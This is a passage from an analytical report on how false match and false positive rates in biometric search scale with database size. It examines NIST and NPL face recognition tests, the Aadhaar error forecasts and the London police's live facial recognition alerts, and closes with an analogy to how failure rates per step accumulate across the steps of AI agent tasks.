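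NIST points out two special cases. In the first, false match rates don't depend on these groups, so only the total size of the gallery matters. Experts generally believe this is true of fingerprints and irises. In the second, people falsely match only members of their own group, and all groups do so at the same rate. Each group's FPIR is then proportional to its numbers in the gallery, so a group that makes up 90% of the gallery has nine times the FPIR of one that makes up 10%.

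Differences in the false positive identification rate (FPIR) between demographic groups can reflect both their unequal numbers in the gallery and their unequal false match rates. With one algorithm on NIST's leaderboard, the FPIR was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. The gallery contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If we assume that nearly all false matches were within groups, dividing each group's FPIR by its number in the gallery gives a false match rate about 60 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 50 times as high for West African women. The roughly tenfold gap in FPIR between East Asian and West African women would then come mostly from their unequal numbers in the gallery. NIST warns that FPIR values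 from this gallery don't carry over to others.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, published in December 2025, reports a test of the face recognition software behind the UK's Police National Database. The testers removed the effect of unequal group sizes by building a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs, with about 30,000 each of Asian, Black and White women and men. They then ran 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in the gallery. At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) was 0.04% for White volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers. Among Black volunteers, it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men.

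These rates apply only at a threshold of 0.8, which NPL chose because the differences were large enough there to analyse. At 0.9 there were no false positives in any group, but the software missed 8.1% of the people who were in the gallery, compared with 1.0% at 0.8. The 3,914 searches came from only 401 volunteers, so the upper bound on the false positive rate at 0.9 is about 0.7%, counting each person once, rather than the 0.08% it would be if the searches were independent. The rate of 0.04% for White volunteers is also uncertain, because its standard error is as large as the rate. The exact ratio between 5.5% and 0.04% is therefore very uncertain, although the difference is much too large to be chance.

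NPL also calculated how the results would change with a different mix of probes, keeping the software, gallery and threshold the same. At a threshold of 0.7, a search for someone not in the gallery returned at least one match 34% of the time when all six groups were equally common among the probes. This fell to 15% when NPL weighted the probes to match the population of England and Wales, and to 13% when it weighted them to match arrests.

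### People who are often falsely matched

Error rates also differ between individuals within a group. Biometric engineers call this Doddington's zoo, after George Doddington, who also devised the rule of 30. He sorted speakers in voice recognition tests into types named after animals. Sheep are ordinary people for whom a system works well, and goats are people it often fails to recognise. Lambs are enrolled people whom others easily match, and wolves are people who easily match others.

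False alerts in NPL's Corsight test were concentrated among a few volunteers. At a threshold of 55, three of the 401 volunteers caused all seven false alerts in about 4,000 walks past the cameras. If every volunteer had been equally likely to cause an alert, the chance of three or fewer people causing all seven would have been about one in 90 million. The averages for each group imply that one woman caused five of the seven, on half of her ten walks. At a threshold of 45, there were 48 alerts, caused by 27 volunteers.

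This increases the uncertainty, as it does with prompts that share a template. If the seven alerts in 4,000 walks had been independent, the standard error would have been about 0.07 percentage points. NPL calculated a rate for each person first and got a standard error of 0.13 points, on an FPIR of 0.17%.

Concentration also changes how the FPIR grows. Suppose that the average false match rate is again one in a million, but that 1% of people have a rate of one in 10,000 and everyone else has a rate of zero. With 10,000 people enrolled, the FPIR is 0.6% instead of the 1% that the basic model gives. With a million enrolled, it is 1% instead of 63%, because the susceptible people match someone in nearly every search and the others never do. Real populations are less extreme, but whenever people's rates differ, a forecast from the average false match rate is too high for a large gallery and far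 too low for the few people who cause most of the false positives.

Scaling down to a smaller watchlist has a different problem. If all five of the woman's alerts came from one lookalike among the 180,000 photographs, a random tenth of that watchlist would have a 10% chance of including the lookalike. She would set off alerts on half of her walks if it did and on none if it didn't. The linear rule gives 5% of her walks, which is the correct average over many such watchlists but wrong for each of them.

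### Algorithms that adjust their scores

The binomial model does not apply to a significant minority of search algorithms, which do not make N separate comparisons. According to NIST, some of these algorithms adjust the highest scores between strangers so that the FPIR stays the same as the gallery grows. This also reduces the differences between demographic groups. NIST's example of an algorithm that departs from the model comes from the Japanese company NEC.

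Developers keep the details secret, but one way to get this effect would be to judge each score against the other high scores in the same search. The other top candidates score higher in a larger gallery, so the best candidate would need a higher score to stand out. This would amount to raising the threshold automatically and would presumably have the same drawback, which is that some genuine matches that stand out in a small gallery would be missed in a large one.

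An operator can't tell from a one-to-one test whether a product's algorithm adjusts its scores. If it does, NIST says that only actual searches can reveal the differences between groups. Actual searches must also be the only way to measure how errors grow with gallery size for such an algorithm, since multiplying its false match rate by the gallery size would predict an increase that doesn't happen.

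### Rank-one accuracy

Police investigators often use no threshold. The software returns the most similar faces in order, and an officer looks through them. The usual measure for such searches is rank-one accuracy, the share of searches for enrolled people in which the right person comes first.

Rank-one accuracy usually declines much more slowly than the FPIR grows. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Vareto and colleagues on galleries of 1,000 to 64,000 people, in which each doubling of the gallery lowered accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. It also cites Pangelinan and colleagues, who found that accuracy falls because the best score that any stranger achieves rises as the gallery grows, while the score of the true match hardly changes. The number of enrolled people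 from the same demographic group as the person being searched for matters most. Doubling the number of men in a gallery makes searches for men less accurate but has no noticeable effect on searches for women.

The logarithm follows from the binomial model if searches differ widely in difficulty. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Web Scale on a Budget*, work this out for image search, where the task is to find another picture of the same object. They define the hardness of a search, x, as the share of wrong images that would score higher than the right one. With N wrong images in the gallery, the right one comes first with probability

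(1 − x)^N

which stays close to 1 until N approaches 1/x and then drops quickly.

Suppose that 2% of searches have a hardness between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, another 2% between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, and so on. When the database grows from 10,000 to 100,000 images, the searches that begin to fail are mostly in the second band. When it grows to a million, they are mostly in the third. Each tenfold increase therefore raises the error rate by about two percentage points.

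The formula for rank-one accuracy has the same form as the one for the FPIR, but a stranger has to beat the true match's score rather than the operator's threshold, which is the same in every search. The true match usually scores so high that hardly any stranger could beat it.

Meivar and Avidan tested their method on galleries of up to 100 million images. The method fits a curve to the scores of the highest-scoring wrong images in a sample and extends it to the score of the right one. From a random 5% of the wrong images, they predicted accuracy on the full gallery to within about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, for each of five image-recognition models. Counting how many sampled images beat the right one gave forecasts that were 0.04 to 0.07 too high. If only one wrong image in 50 million beats the right one, a sample of 5 million will probably contain none that do, and a forecast based on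 the count would then be that the search succeeds in a gallery of any size. They describe the logarithmic decline as a regularity in the datasets they studied, not as a universal law.

Rank-one accuracy, however high, doesn't measure errors in searches for people who aren't in the gallery. In the Police National Database test, NPL ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery, and the right person came first in 3,510. But without a threshold, a search for someone who isn't in the gallery also returns a list of faces, all of them wrong.

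The top-ranked wrong match also becomes more convincing as the gallery grows. Argueta and colleagues took the most similar stranger from galleries of 500, 5,000 and 24,000 photographs and placed each one in a police-style line-up with five other faces. Participants picked the innocent stranger more often, and with more confidence, when the stranger came from a larger gallery.

### Forecasting accuracy from small galleries

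The straight line against log N fits some measured curves well, but extending it to larger databases can give badly wrong forecasts. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, give an example in which a technique identifies 99% of people correctly in a gallery of 100 and 80% in a gallery of 1,000. For a gallery of 10,000, the straight line gives 61%, while their model predicts 21%.

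In the model, a technique can only sort people into types, such as everyone with the same postcode, sex and date of birth. If four people in the gallery are of the same type, the technique can only pick one of them at random, and is right a quarter of the time. A simplified version with 2,150 equally common types comes close to the example. In a gallery of 100 people, nearly everyone is the only one of their type, and the technique identifies 98% of them correctly. With 1,000 people, it identifies 80% correctly. With 10,000 people, each type has between four and five people on average, and the technique identifies 21% correctly.

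In real populations, some types are more common than others, so the model has two parameters. Entropy measures how finely the technique divides people on average, and tail complexity describes how much of the population belongs to rare types. If many people belong to rare types, accuracy declines slowly over a very wide range of gallery sizes, but if few do, it stays high for a while and then collapses. The user measures accuracy at several small gallery sizes, finds the two parameters that fit best, and uses them to calculate accuracy at the larger size.

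Rocher and colleagues tested the model on 476 accuracy curves. Of these, 400 were for exact matching, which uses fixed facts such as demographic data or browser settings. Another 18 were for sparse matching, in which an attacker knows a few items from a long record, such as some of the apps on a person's phone. The remaining 58 were for what they call robust matching, in which a machine-learning model matches inexact data. This includes face recognition and the recognition of people by their writing style or movements. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error of the forecasts in percentage points, for their model and for two simpler curves with the same number of parameters.

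| Matching | Growth from test to forecast | Rocher and colleagues | Exponential curve | Polynomial curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 10 times | 5.1 | 15.5 | 14.6 |
| Sparse | 10 times | 3.6 | 12.4 | 9.2 |
| Robust | 10 times | 10.2 | 17.5 | 26.2 |
| Exact | 1,000 times | 29.0 | 31.5 | 48.4 |
| Sparse | 1,000 times | 32.6 | 30.2 | 39.5 |
| Robust | 1,000 times | 23.4 | 34.0 | 38.6 |

For a tenfold increase in database size, the model is clearly better than the simpler curves, which earlier researchers had used for face recognition. The 5.1-point error in Rocher and colleagues' summary is for exact matching, and the error for the group that includes faces is twice as large. For a hundredfold increase, the errors are 10 to 18 points.

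The model is of little use for predicting accuracy in a gallery a thousand times larger than the largest one measured. Its errors were 23 to 33 percentage points, while picking a random number between zero and the last measured accuracy would have given errors of 29 to 35. The paper also forecasts that FaceNet, a Google face recognition system from the mid-2010s, could correctly identify 62% of people from a single photograph in a gallery of all 7.53 billion humans. The measurements behind that forecast stop at a million faces, so it extrapolates 7,500-fold. Accuracy for faces plausibly declines slowly, but the 62% could easily be wrong by tens of points.

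The model also assumes that the person is somewhere in the gallery, so it can't predict the FPIR.

### Searches of 12 million faces

NIST's largest test gallery contains mugshots of 12 million people. The best algorithm reached 99.88% accuracy on it in February 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In August 2026, the company behind that algorithm announced that it had again come first in the 12-million-person test, but gave no error rate (IDEMIA Public Security, 2026).

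Grother enrolled a 2004 portrait of himself among 12 million other people and searched for it with ten current algorithms, using pictures taken in shadow, from above, and in full profile. For most of these pictures, the algorithms ranked the portrait first with a high score, but for one they did not find him at all. He concludes that a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed every time if the person is enrolled, the enrolled picture is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and its quality is good enough. He lists twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks and demographic differences as exceptions.

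Picture quality can matter more than the size of the gallery. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same videos. At an airport boarding gate, with 48,000 people enrolled, the share of people missed fell from 9% to zero. In news footage of celebrities, with only 935 people enrolled, it fell from 62% to 20%, even though the testers allowed 100 false positives there and only one at the gate. Poor pictures can also raise the false match rate. Grother shows that faces of only 32 by 24 pixels can get high similarity scores when compared with strangers, and that one algorithm's false match rate rose as faces turned away from the camera. Multiplying a rate measured on good portraits by N will therefore underestimate the false positives from a street camera.

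With 12 million people enrolled, some pairs labeled as different people score as high as true matches. Grother attributes some of these scores to people enrolled under two identities by mistake, in which case the software is right to match them, and the rest to twins and siblings.

A test on random pairs is unlikely to reveal false matches between identical twins. About 0.7% of Americans are identical twins, according to Grother. In a population of roughly 340 million, only about one random pair in 50 billion would be identical twins, so even a test with billions of comparisons would probably include none. If the software couldn't tell twins apart, they would add about 0.025 percentage points to the FPIR in a search of 12 million randomly chosen Americans, and 0.7 points in a search of every American except the person in the probe. Raising the threshold would do little to prevent this, because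 identical twins often score as high as two photographs of one person.

NPL had one pair of identical twins among its 401 volunteers. Comparisons between the twins gave scores in the normal range for a single person, and NPL left them out when it calculated the FPIR. That is reasonable for a test of 401 people, but a national database such as India's Aadhaar will contain both twins from most pairs.

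## Did biometric tests predict errors in large deployments?

Few biometric operators publish error rates from live systems. The authority that runs Aadhaar, India's identity database, did so once, when it had enrolled 84 million people. A critic used the result to forecast the error rate for 1.2 billion people. London police publish how many false alerts their face recognition cameras produce, and we can compare that number with an earlier test of the same software.

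### The 2010 Aadhaar trial

The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) gives each resident a 12-digit number, and nobody may have two. When someone enrols, the system compares their ten fingerprints and two irises with those of everyone already enrolled. A false positive means the system wrongly matches a newcomer to an existing record, and the newcomer may be refused a number. A false negative means someone who enrols twice gets a second number.

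UIDAI ran a trial between March and June 2010, mostly in rural parts of three states. About 75,000 people enrolled, and 60,000 of them enrolled again three weeks later, which gave UIDAI known duplicates. UIDAI's 2012 report *Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Enrollment* describes the trial as adequate support for extending the system to all residents. The matching analysis used two sets of 20,000 people, at a threshold with a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.0025%, according to the trial report as quoted in Moneylife's *How UIDAI goofed up pilot test results*.

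David Moss, who had campaigned against Britain's identity card scheme, took the same figure as proof that Aadhaar could not work. A population of 1.2 billion forms 720 million billion pairs. In a paper that Krishnaswamy (2011) reposted as *India's ID card scheme*, Moss multiplied the number of pairs by 0.0025% and got 18 trillion false positives, or 15,000 for every resident.

Moss mistakenly applied the FPIR, which is the rate for a whole search, to each comparison. The 40,000 people in the trial form about 800 million pairs. If 0.0025% of those pairs had matched falsely, there would have been about 20,000 false matches, and each person would have been in one on average. The FPIR could then hardly have been as low as 0.0025%.

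But the forecast for Aadhaar is still wrong after correcting the mistake. If a search of 20,000 people has an FPIR of 0.0025%, the false match rate is about 1.25 in a billion. The binomial model then gives an FPIR of 10% with 84 million people enrolled and 78% with 1.2 billion.

The trial was too small to support either UIDAI's confidence or this more pessimistic forecast. An FPIR of 0.0025% is one false positive in 40,000 searches, about the lowest rate that a trial of this size could measure. Even if all 800 million comparisons had produced no false matches, the FPIR at 84 million people could still have been as high as 27%, by the rule of three. The real upper bound is even higher because the compared pairs overlap and so aren't independent.

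Privacy International's *ID systems analysed* raises a different objection, that searching for duplicates at national scale would be virtually impossible because it requires so many comparisons. But UIDAI was making about 100 trillion comparisons a day by the end of 2011, so computing power was not the obstacle.

### The rate at 84 million

UIDAI then measured the FPIR on the working system. It searched the database of 84 million people for 4 million probes and counted 2,309 false positives, a rate of 0.057%, according to slides by its head of technology (Nadhamuni, in *Measurement of Very Large Scale Biometric Systems*). At a million enrolments a day, UIDAI expected its staff to review about 570 such cases daily.

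The measured rate was about 170 times lower than the 10% the trial implied. UIDAI had presumably set a much stricter threshold by then, and it was using matching programs from three competing suppliers. With 2,309 errors, the sampling error is only about 4% either way if the searches were independent, so any large inaccuracy in the rate would have to come from how UIDAI counted.

UIDAI did not know in advance which of the 4 million people were new, so it compared the three programs' answers and reviewed cases by hand. In one false positive shown in the slides, one program reported a match and the other two did not. If all three programs had made the same false match, UIDAI could have missed the error unless a reviewer noticed it. The true FPIR may therefore have been somewhat higher than 0.057%.

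The specifications of the scanners had implied a lower rate. Hans Varghese Mathews of the Centre for Internet and Society, a research organisation in Bangalore, worked this out in a technical paper (Mathews, in *Biometric identification*). UIDAI had not published its matching rule, but he concluded that a match required both irises and at least one finger to agree. If these agreements are independent, the chance of a false match between two people is

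(iris error)² × [1 − (1 − fingerprint error)^10]

Mathews's result is about 1.2 in a trillion, which gives a false positive identification rate of 0.0097% with 84 million people enrolled. The measured rate was almost six times as high. He suggests that manufacturers estimate their error rates in laboratories, and that scanners do worse when operators have to enrol a large population quickly.

This calculation seems to contain a misprint. The paper gives a fingerprint error of 1 in 500 and an iris error of 1 in 13,100, but those figures produce a false match rate 100 times higher than the one he uses. An iris error of 1 in 131,000 reproduces his result exactly, so a zero is probably missing. If 1 in 13,100 were correct, the specification would imply an FPIR of 0.97%, and the working system would have done 17 times better than specified instead of six times worse.

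Even with the misprint corrected, the factor of six is not a clean comparison between laboratory and field, because it depends on Mathews's guess about the matching rule and on the assumption that irises and fingers fail independently. A poor enrolment can violate that assumption by spoiling all of a person's records at once. Nadhamuni's slides mention operators who used their own biometrics to help residents enrol, and attempts that mixed the biometrics of different people. Nadhamuni seems to attribute 40% of suspected duplicates to such irregularities, which no scanner specification would include.

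### The forecast for 1.2 billion

In 2012 UIDAI announced that its system was ready for 1.2 billion people, about 14 times as many as in the measurement (UIDAI). In its report, the agency warned against inferring Aadhaar's performance from systems ten to a thousand times smaller, but its only forecast of the FPIR was that it would stay manageable.

Mathews (2016), in *Flaws in the UIDAI Process*, supplied one. He estimated that 1 in 121 people would have biometrics that matched someone else's once UIDAI had enrolled 1.2 billion, and he called this far too high. The figure follows from linear growth:

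0.0577% × 1,200/84 = 0.82%, or 1 in 121

The exact binomial formula gives 1 in 122.

This is the FPIR for the last person to enrol. The first person is compared against an empty database and can't cause a false positive. The chance then rises steadily, so the average over the whole enrolment is about half the final rate, or 0.41%. Mathews's earlier paper accordingly forecast 4,924,539 mistaken matches among 1.2 billion enrolments, which is 1 in 244. The two figures are consistent because each false match involves two people but is detected only once, when the second of them enrols.

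The earlier paper also forecast how many matches would be genuine duplicates. UIDAI had estimated about 0.5% of enrolments were second attempts by the same person. Mathews assumed this share would stay constant while false matches became more common.

| Enrolments | All matches | Mistaken matches | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 million | 534,010 | 34,180 | 6% |
| Last 100 million | 1,280,208 | 780,382 | 61% |
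| All 1.2 billion | 10,922,437 | 4,924,539 | 45% |

Nearly all the matches officials reviewed early in the programme would therefore be real duplicates, but most of those near the end would be false.

UIDAI replied in *Erring on Aadhaar* (2016) that Mathews had made serious mathematical errors and ignored how the system operated, and that the problem did not exist. Pranesh Prakash (2016), also of the Centre for Internet and Society, answered two of UIDAI's specific objections.

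One objection was that Mathews had assumed without justification that the false positive identification rate (FPIR) grows linearly. Prakash points out that UIDAI's own 2012 report stated that "FPIR rate grows linearly with the database size". Mathews had derived upper and lower bounds, and the straight line is only the upper one. The bounds differ by less than 1% at 1.2 billion people, so the objection hardly affects the forecast.

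The other objection was that Mathews had ignored how the ROC curve, which plots false positives against misses at every threshold, can flatten. UIDAI said that the curve becomes flatter when a system combines more fingers and irises. Prakash answers that the curve only helps the operator choose a threshold, and that Mathews started from the FPIR measured after UIDAI had chosen one. This is correct as long as the threshold stays the same. But a flat curve means an operator can raise the threshold as the database grows and miss few additional duplicates. NIST's iris results show how small the increase in misses can be when a system uses both eyes. UIDAI could therefore have avoided the increase Mathews predicted.

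Mathews's forecast is best read as an estimate of what would happen if UIDAI changed nothing. Even then, it extrapolates from a measurement at only one database size. If some of the 2,309 false positives came from enrolment mistakes rather than chance resemblance, those errors may not grow in proportion to the database. UIDAI could have checked by running the same 4 million searches against half of its records. If false positives do grow in proportion, their number should have halved.

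Whether 0.82% is too high also depends on the reviewers. At a million enrolments a day, they would have to resolve about 8,200 false positives instead of 570. Mathews found that a reviewer would rarely have to examine more than one matching record per case, so UIDAI could reasonably have called this workload manageable. But if the reviewers wrongly upheld 1% of the 4.9 million mistaken matches (an invented share), about 49,000 people would be refused a number.

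No FPIR for a larger database seems to have been published since. In September 2016, Prakash complained that UIDAI had neither shown its own calculations nor released newer data. Aadhaar had about 1.34 billion live holders by March 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Aadhaar is the world's largest biometric identity system* (2026). If the FPIR grew linearly with the size of the database, it would be 0.92% at that size.

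### Duplicate numbers

UIDAI's forecast of false negatives can be compared with a later record. UIDAI had measured a false negative identification rate (FNIR) of 0.035%, based on 11 misses in 32,000 searches for people who were already enrolled. If 0.5% of 1.2 billion enrolments were second attempts and the system missed 0.035% of those, about 2,100 people would get a second number. In its report, UIDAI therefore expected only a few thousand duplicates nationwide.

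By November 2019, UIDAI had cancelled nearly 475,000 duplicate numbers, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (2021). That is more than 200 times the forecast and an average of about 145 a day since 2010, but still only about one number in 2,600. The true number of duplicates may be higher, since UIDAI could cancel only those it had found.

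The measured miss rate can't account for all 475,000 of these duplicates. At that rate, people would have had to make about 1.4 billion attempts to enrol a second time, more than one per resident.

One explanation is that many duplicates came from people without usable biometrics, whom the measurement didn't cover. UIDAI told the auditor in 2019 that its search for duplicates was 99.9% accurate but slightly less accurate for people with poor biometrics. It had also issued about 115 million numbers to children under five without taking fingerprints or iris scans. The auditor notes that a child whose number UIDAI had deactivated might later have enrolled again.

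UIDAI's method of measuring misses may also have understated the FNIR. When UIDAI identifies duplicates by comparing its three programs, it may never count a duplicate that all three miss. With 130 million people enrolled, UIDAI ran a separate check using 21,000 duplicates that it had confirmed from names and other personal details. Nadhamuni reports a result comparable to the first, but adds that these duplicates seemed to have better images than the general population. His slide gives the rate as 0.0004%, which is impossible because a single miss in 21,000 is 0.005%. He probably meant a proportion of 0.0004, or 0.04%.

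The auditor's figures can't be used to check Mathews's forecast, because he was predicting false positives and a cancelled duplicate is a false negative. The auditor also found cases in which UIDAI had issued numbers to different residents with the same biometric data (Comptroller and Auditor General of India), but gave no national count. UIDAI did not supply the dates of the duplicate numbers or the time it took to find them, so the auditor couldn't tell whether duplicates became more common as the database grew.

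### Live facial recognition in London

The Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, places cameras in busy streets and uses software from the Japanese company NEC to compare passers-by with a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested this software on the same volunteers' walks that it later used to test Corsight's. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the results for about 4,000 walks and a watchlist of 178,000 images.

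NPL scaled the results down to smaller watchlists in proportion to their size. Most of the watchlists the police used in 2026 had 17,000 to 18,700 images, so projecting the measured rate to their setting means dividing it by about ten. The last column applies the reduced rate to the 3,147,436 faces that the force scanned between September 2024 and September 2025.

| Threshold | Enrolled volunteers missed | False alert rate, 178,000 images | Projected rate, 17,800 images | Projected false alerts |
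|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 6% | 1.15% | 1 in 870 | 3,600 |
| 0.58 | 12% | 0.48% | 1 in 2,100 | 1,500 |
| 0.60 | 15% | 0.25% | 1 in 4,000 | 790 |
| 0.62 | 18% | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 | 160 |
| 0.64 | 21% | none seen | at most 1 in 13,000 | at most 240 |

The force used a threshold of 0.64 throughout 2026, and the projection assumes it did so in the earlier year too. NPL saw no false alerts at that threshold, so the last row is a 95% upper bound from the rule of three. The bound is higher than the estimate for 0.62 because it allows for the possibility that NPL saw no false alerts by chance. It also assumes the walks were independent. If we count each of the roughly 400 volunteers once, the bound rises about tenfold, to around 2,300 false alerts.

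The Metropolitan Police recorded 10 false alerts among more than three million faces, a rate it reported as 0.0003% (Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025)). This is about one false alert in 315,000 faces. Counts of rare independent events follow the Poisson distribution, so a count of 10 is compatible at 95% confidence with an expected count between 4.8 and 18.4. The underlying rate was therefore probably between one in 656,000 and one in 171,000.

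The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), a log of deployments up to 16 October 2026, gives a second count. Its 295 entries total 17 confirmed false alerts among about 4.65 million faces, or one in 273,000, with a 95% interval from one in 469,000 to one in 171,000. The earlier year's rate would have predicted 15 false alerts for that many faces.

| Source of forecast | Forecast for 2026 | Recorded |
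|---|---|---|
| NPL test at 0.64, walks independent | at most 350 | 17 |
| NPL test at 0.62 | 230 | 17 |
| Police record, September 2024 to September 2025 | 15 | 17 |

So the test gave a correct upper bound but a poor estimate. If we scale the police rate up to NPL's watchlist of 178,000, NPL should have expected only about 0.14 false alerts in its 4,000 walks, so seeing none was by far the most likely result. NPL would have needed about 870,000 walks to see the 30 errors required by the rule of 30. The two police counts together contain 27 false alerts, nearly enough to meet that rule.

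Extending the trend from lower thresholds might give a better estimate for 0.64. Between 0.56 and 0.62, the false alert rate fell by a factor of about 2.8 for each 0.02 increase in the threshold. Another such drop would give about one false alert in 57,000 faces on a police watchlist, or about 80 in 2026. That is still nearly five times the recorded number, but much closer than the upper bound. NPL's companion test with still photographs points to a similar range. In 3,943 searches for people who weren't in the database, one volunteer scored above 0.64, with a highest score of 0.653.

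The remaining gap could come from differences between the volunteers and the public. About 29% of the walks were by Black volunteers, who set off most of the false alerts at low thresholds. NPL's watchlist also contained equal numbers of Asian, Black and White people, unlike a typical police watchlist. In addition, NPL counted walks by known people, while the police estimate the number of faces seen. If the police software counts some passers-by more than once, the rate per person is higher than the rate per face.

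The assumption of linear scaling probably doesn't explain why the projection was too high. NIST's example of an algorithm whose FPIR does not grow in the usual way came from NEC, as did the police software. But if the police software behaved like that, dividing by ten would have made the projection too low. The police log doesn't allow a direct test of the scaling because nearly all the watchlists are about the same size.

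The count of 17 also depends on how officers classify alerts. The log lists about 50 alerts as true but unconfirmed, and leaves some alerts in a few rows unclassified. If all of these were false, the count would be about 80. This is unlikely, but the range from 17 to about 80 is wider than the Poisson interval.

Much older results would have been a worse guide than NPL's test. Mansfield reports that an earlier version of NEC's software, with watchlists of 2,000 to 4,000 images, averaged about one false alert per 1,000 people. The force's later rate was far lower despite its longer watchlists, so a forecast based on the old rate would have been hundreds of times too high, even before correcting for watchlist size.

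### The share of false alerts involving Black people

Eight of the 10 people in the 2024–25 false alerts were Black. The police force said the sample was very small and any demographic imbalances were "not statistically significant" (BBC, *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, 2025).

We can test this by calculating how likely it is that eight or more of the 10 false alerts would involve Black people if the software treated everyone alike. Each false alert would then involve a Black person with a probability equal to the share of Black people among the faces scanned. The force's statement doesn't include that share, but we can do the calculation for any value.

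| Black share of scanned faces | Chance of eight or more out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 13.5% | 1 in 260,000 |
| 25% | 1 in 2,400 |
| 40% | 1 in 81 |
| 50% | 1 in 18 |

The result would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if Black people made up at least 49% of the faces scanned, or 44% under a two-sided test, which also allows for an imbalance in the other direction. In the 2021 census, 13.5% of Londoners described themselves as Black. The share must be higher at some of the force's regular locations, such as Brixton, Peckham and Croydon, but the force also scans large crowds at Oxford Circus and Tottenham Court Road, so an overall share of 44% is hard to believe.

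The imbalance is therefore very probably statistically significant, although the small sample leaves its size uncertain. If 25% of the scanned faces belonged to Black people, their false alert rate would be 12 times everyone else's, and if 40% did, it would be six times. In both cases the rate for Black people would still be below one in 90,000.

NPL's test had given some warning. At a threshold of 0.56, 22 of the 33 volunteers with false alerts were Black, a statistically significant difference. At 0.60, it was four out of six, a similar proportion but too few people to be significant. At 0.64, there were no false alerts, and Mansfield writes that the FPIR is "identically 0.0 for all demographic groups". NPL counted the software as equitable at both 0.60 and 0.64, because its criteria accepted either a difference that wasn't significant or the absence of false positives. But finding no false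 alerts in 4,000 walks doesn't mean there would be none in three million, and the police record contains the kind of difference that the test was too small to find at 0.64.

### When most alerts are wrong

The British Transport Police tried live facial recognition at some of London's busiest stations. Their cameras scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false (Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026)). Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, called the figures laughable.

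The false alert rate per face at the stations was about the same as the Metropolitan Police's. At one false alert per 273,000 faces, 330,000 faces should produce about 1.2 false alerts. But every alert at the stations was wrong, while only 17 of the 2,878 alerts (0.6%) in the Metropolitan Police's 2026 log were confirmed as false.

The difference comes from the number of correct alerts. If T is the share of scanned faces that set off a correct alert and F is the share that set off a false one, then

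share of alerts that are correct = T/(T + F)

The Metropolitan Police had about one correct alert for every 1,600 faces, so only a tiny minority of its alerts were false. At that rate, the stations would have produced about 200 correct alerts. They produced none, perhaps because hardly anyone on the watchlist passed the cameras, or because the software missed those who did.

With no correct alerts in 330,000 faces, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 110,000 for T, the rate of correct alerts per face. If T were that high and F, the false alert rate, were the Metropolitan Police's one in 273,000, about 71% of alerts would be correct. If T were one in a million and F stayed the same, only 21% would be correct.

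## What in AI use corresponds to the size of a biometric database?

A biometric system has two sizes: the number of people in its database and the number of searches it runs. An AI model's query volume corresponds to the number of searches. The size of the database corresponds to the number of chances to fail within one task. These can be repeated attempts at the same request, turns in a conversation, or the steps of an AI agent, a model that works through a task by itself, for example by running programs or using websites.

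### Gallery size and number of searches

In NIST's model, a larger gallery makes a false positive more likely in each search, while more searches raise only the total number of false positives. Suppose a matcher with a false match rate of one in a million searches a gallery of 10,000 for 1,000 people who aren't in it. Each search has about a 1% chance of a false positive, so the operator should expect about 10. Running ten times as many searches would raise the expected number to about 100 but leave each person's chance at 1%. If the gallery were ten times as large instead, each person's chance would rise to about 9.5%, and the operator should expect about 95 false positives from the original 1,000 searches.

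| Biometric search | Use of an AI model |
|---|---|
| One comparison | One attempt, turn or step |
| One search | One task or conversation |
| Gallery size | Attempts, turns or steps per task |
| Number of searches | Number of tasks |
| False match rate (FMR) | Failure rate per step |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Share of tasks with at least one failure |

If ten times as many people each ask a chatbot one question, there will be ten times as many incidents, but no user is at greater risk. If each person instead gives an agent a task with ten times as many steps, each user's risk can be up to ten times as high.

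A forecast therefore has to use a failure rate and a volume in the same unit. Multiplying a rate per step by a number of 200-step tasks gives a failure count 200 times too low. The choice of unit can also reverse a trend. In *SafeManip* (2026), a safety benchmark for robots, the share of runs with at least one safety violation rose from 12% for the simplest tasks to 60% for long ones. But exposure to unsafe states fell with task length when measured per event that could have caused a violation, because long tasks contain more such events.

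### Even and uneven risk

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 200 steps is

1 − 0.999^200 = 18%

The average rate per step is also 0.1% if 1% of tasks have a 10% chance of failure at each step and the other 99% never fail. Then only about 1% of tasks are affected, however long they are.

| Steps per task | Tasks affected, 0.1% risk at every step | Tasks affected, all risk in 1% of tasks |
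|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.65% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.99% |
| 200 | 18% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |

If the agent carries on after each failure, a million 200-step tasks will contain about 200,000 failures whether the risk is even or uneven across tasks. The failures fall in about 181,000 tasks when the risk is even, but in only 10,000 tasks, with about 20 in each, when it is uneven. Biometrics has the same pattern, known as Doddington's zoo, in which a few people cause most of the false matches.

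When single queries are drawn independently from one source, the chance of an incident depends only on the average failure rate, not on how much the rate varies between queries.

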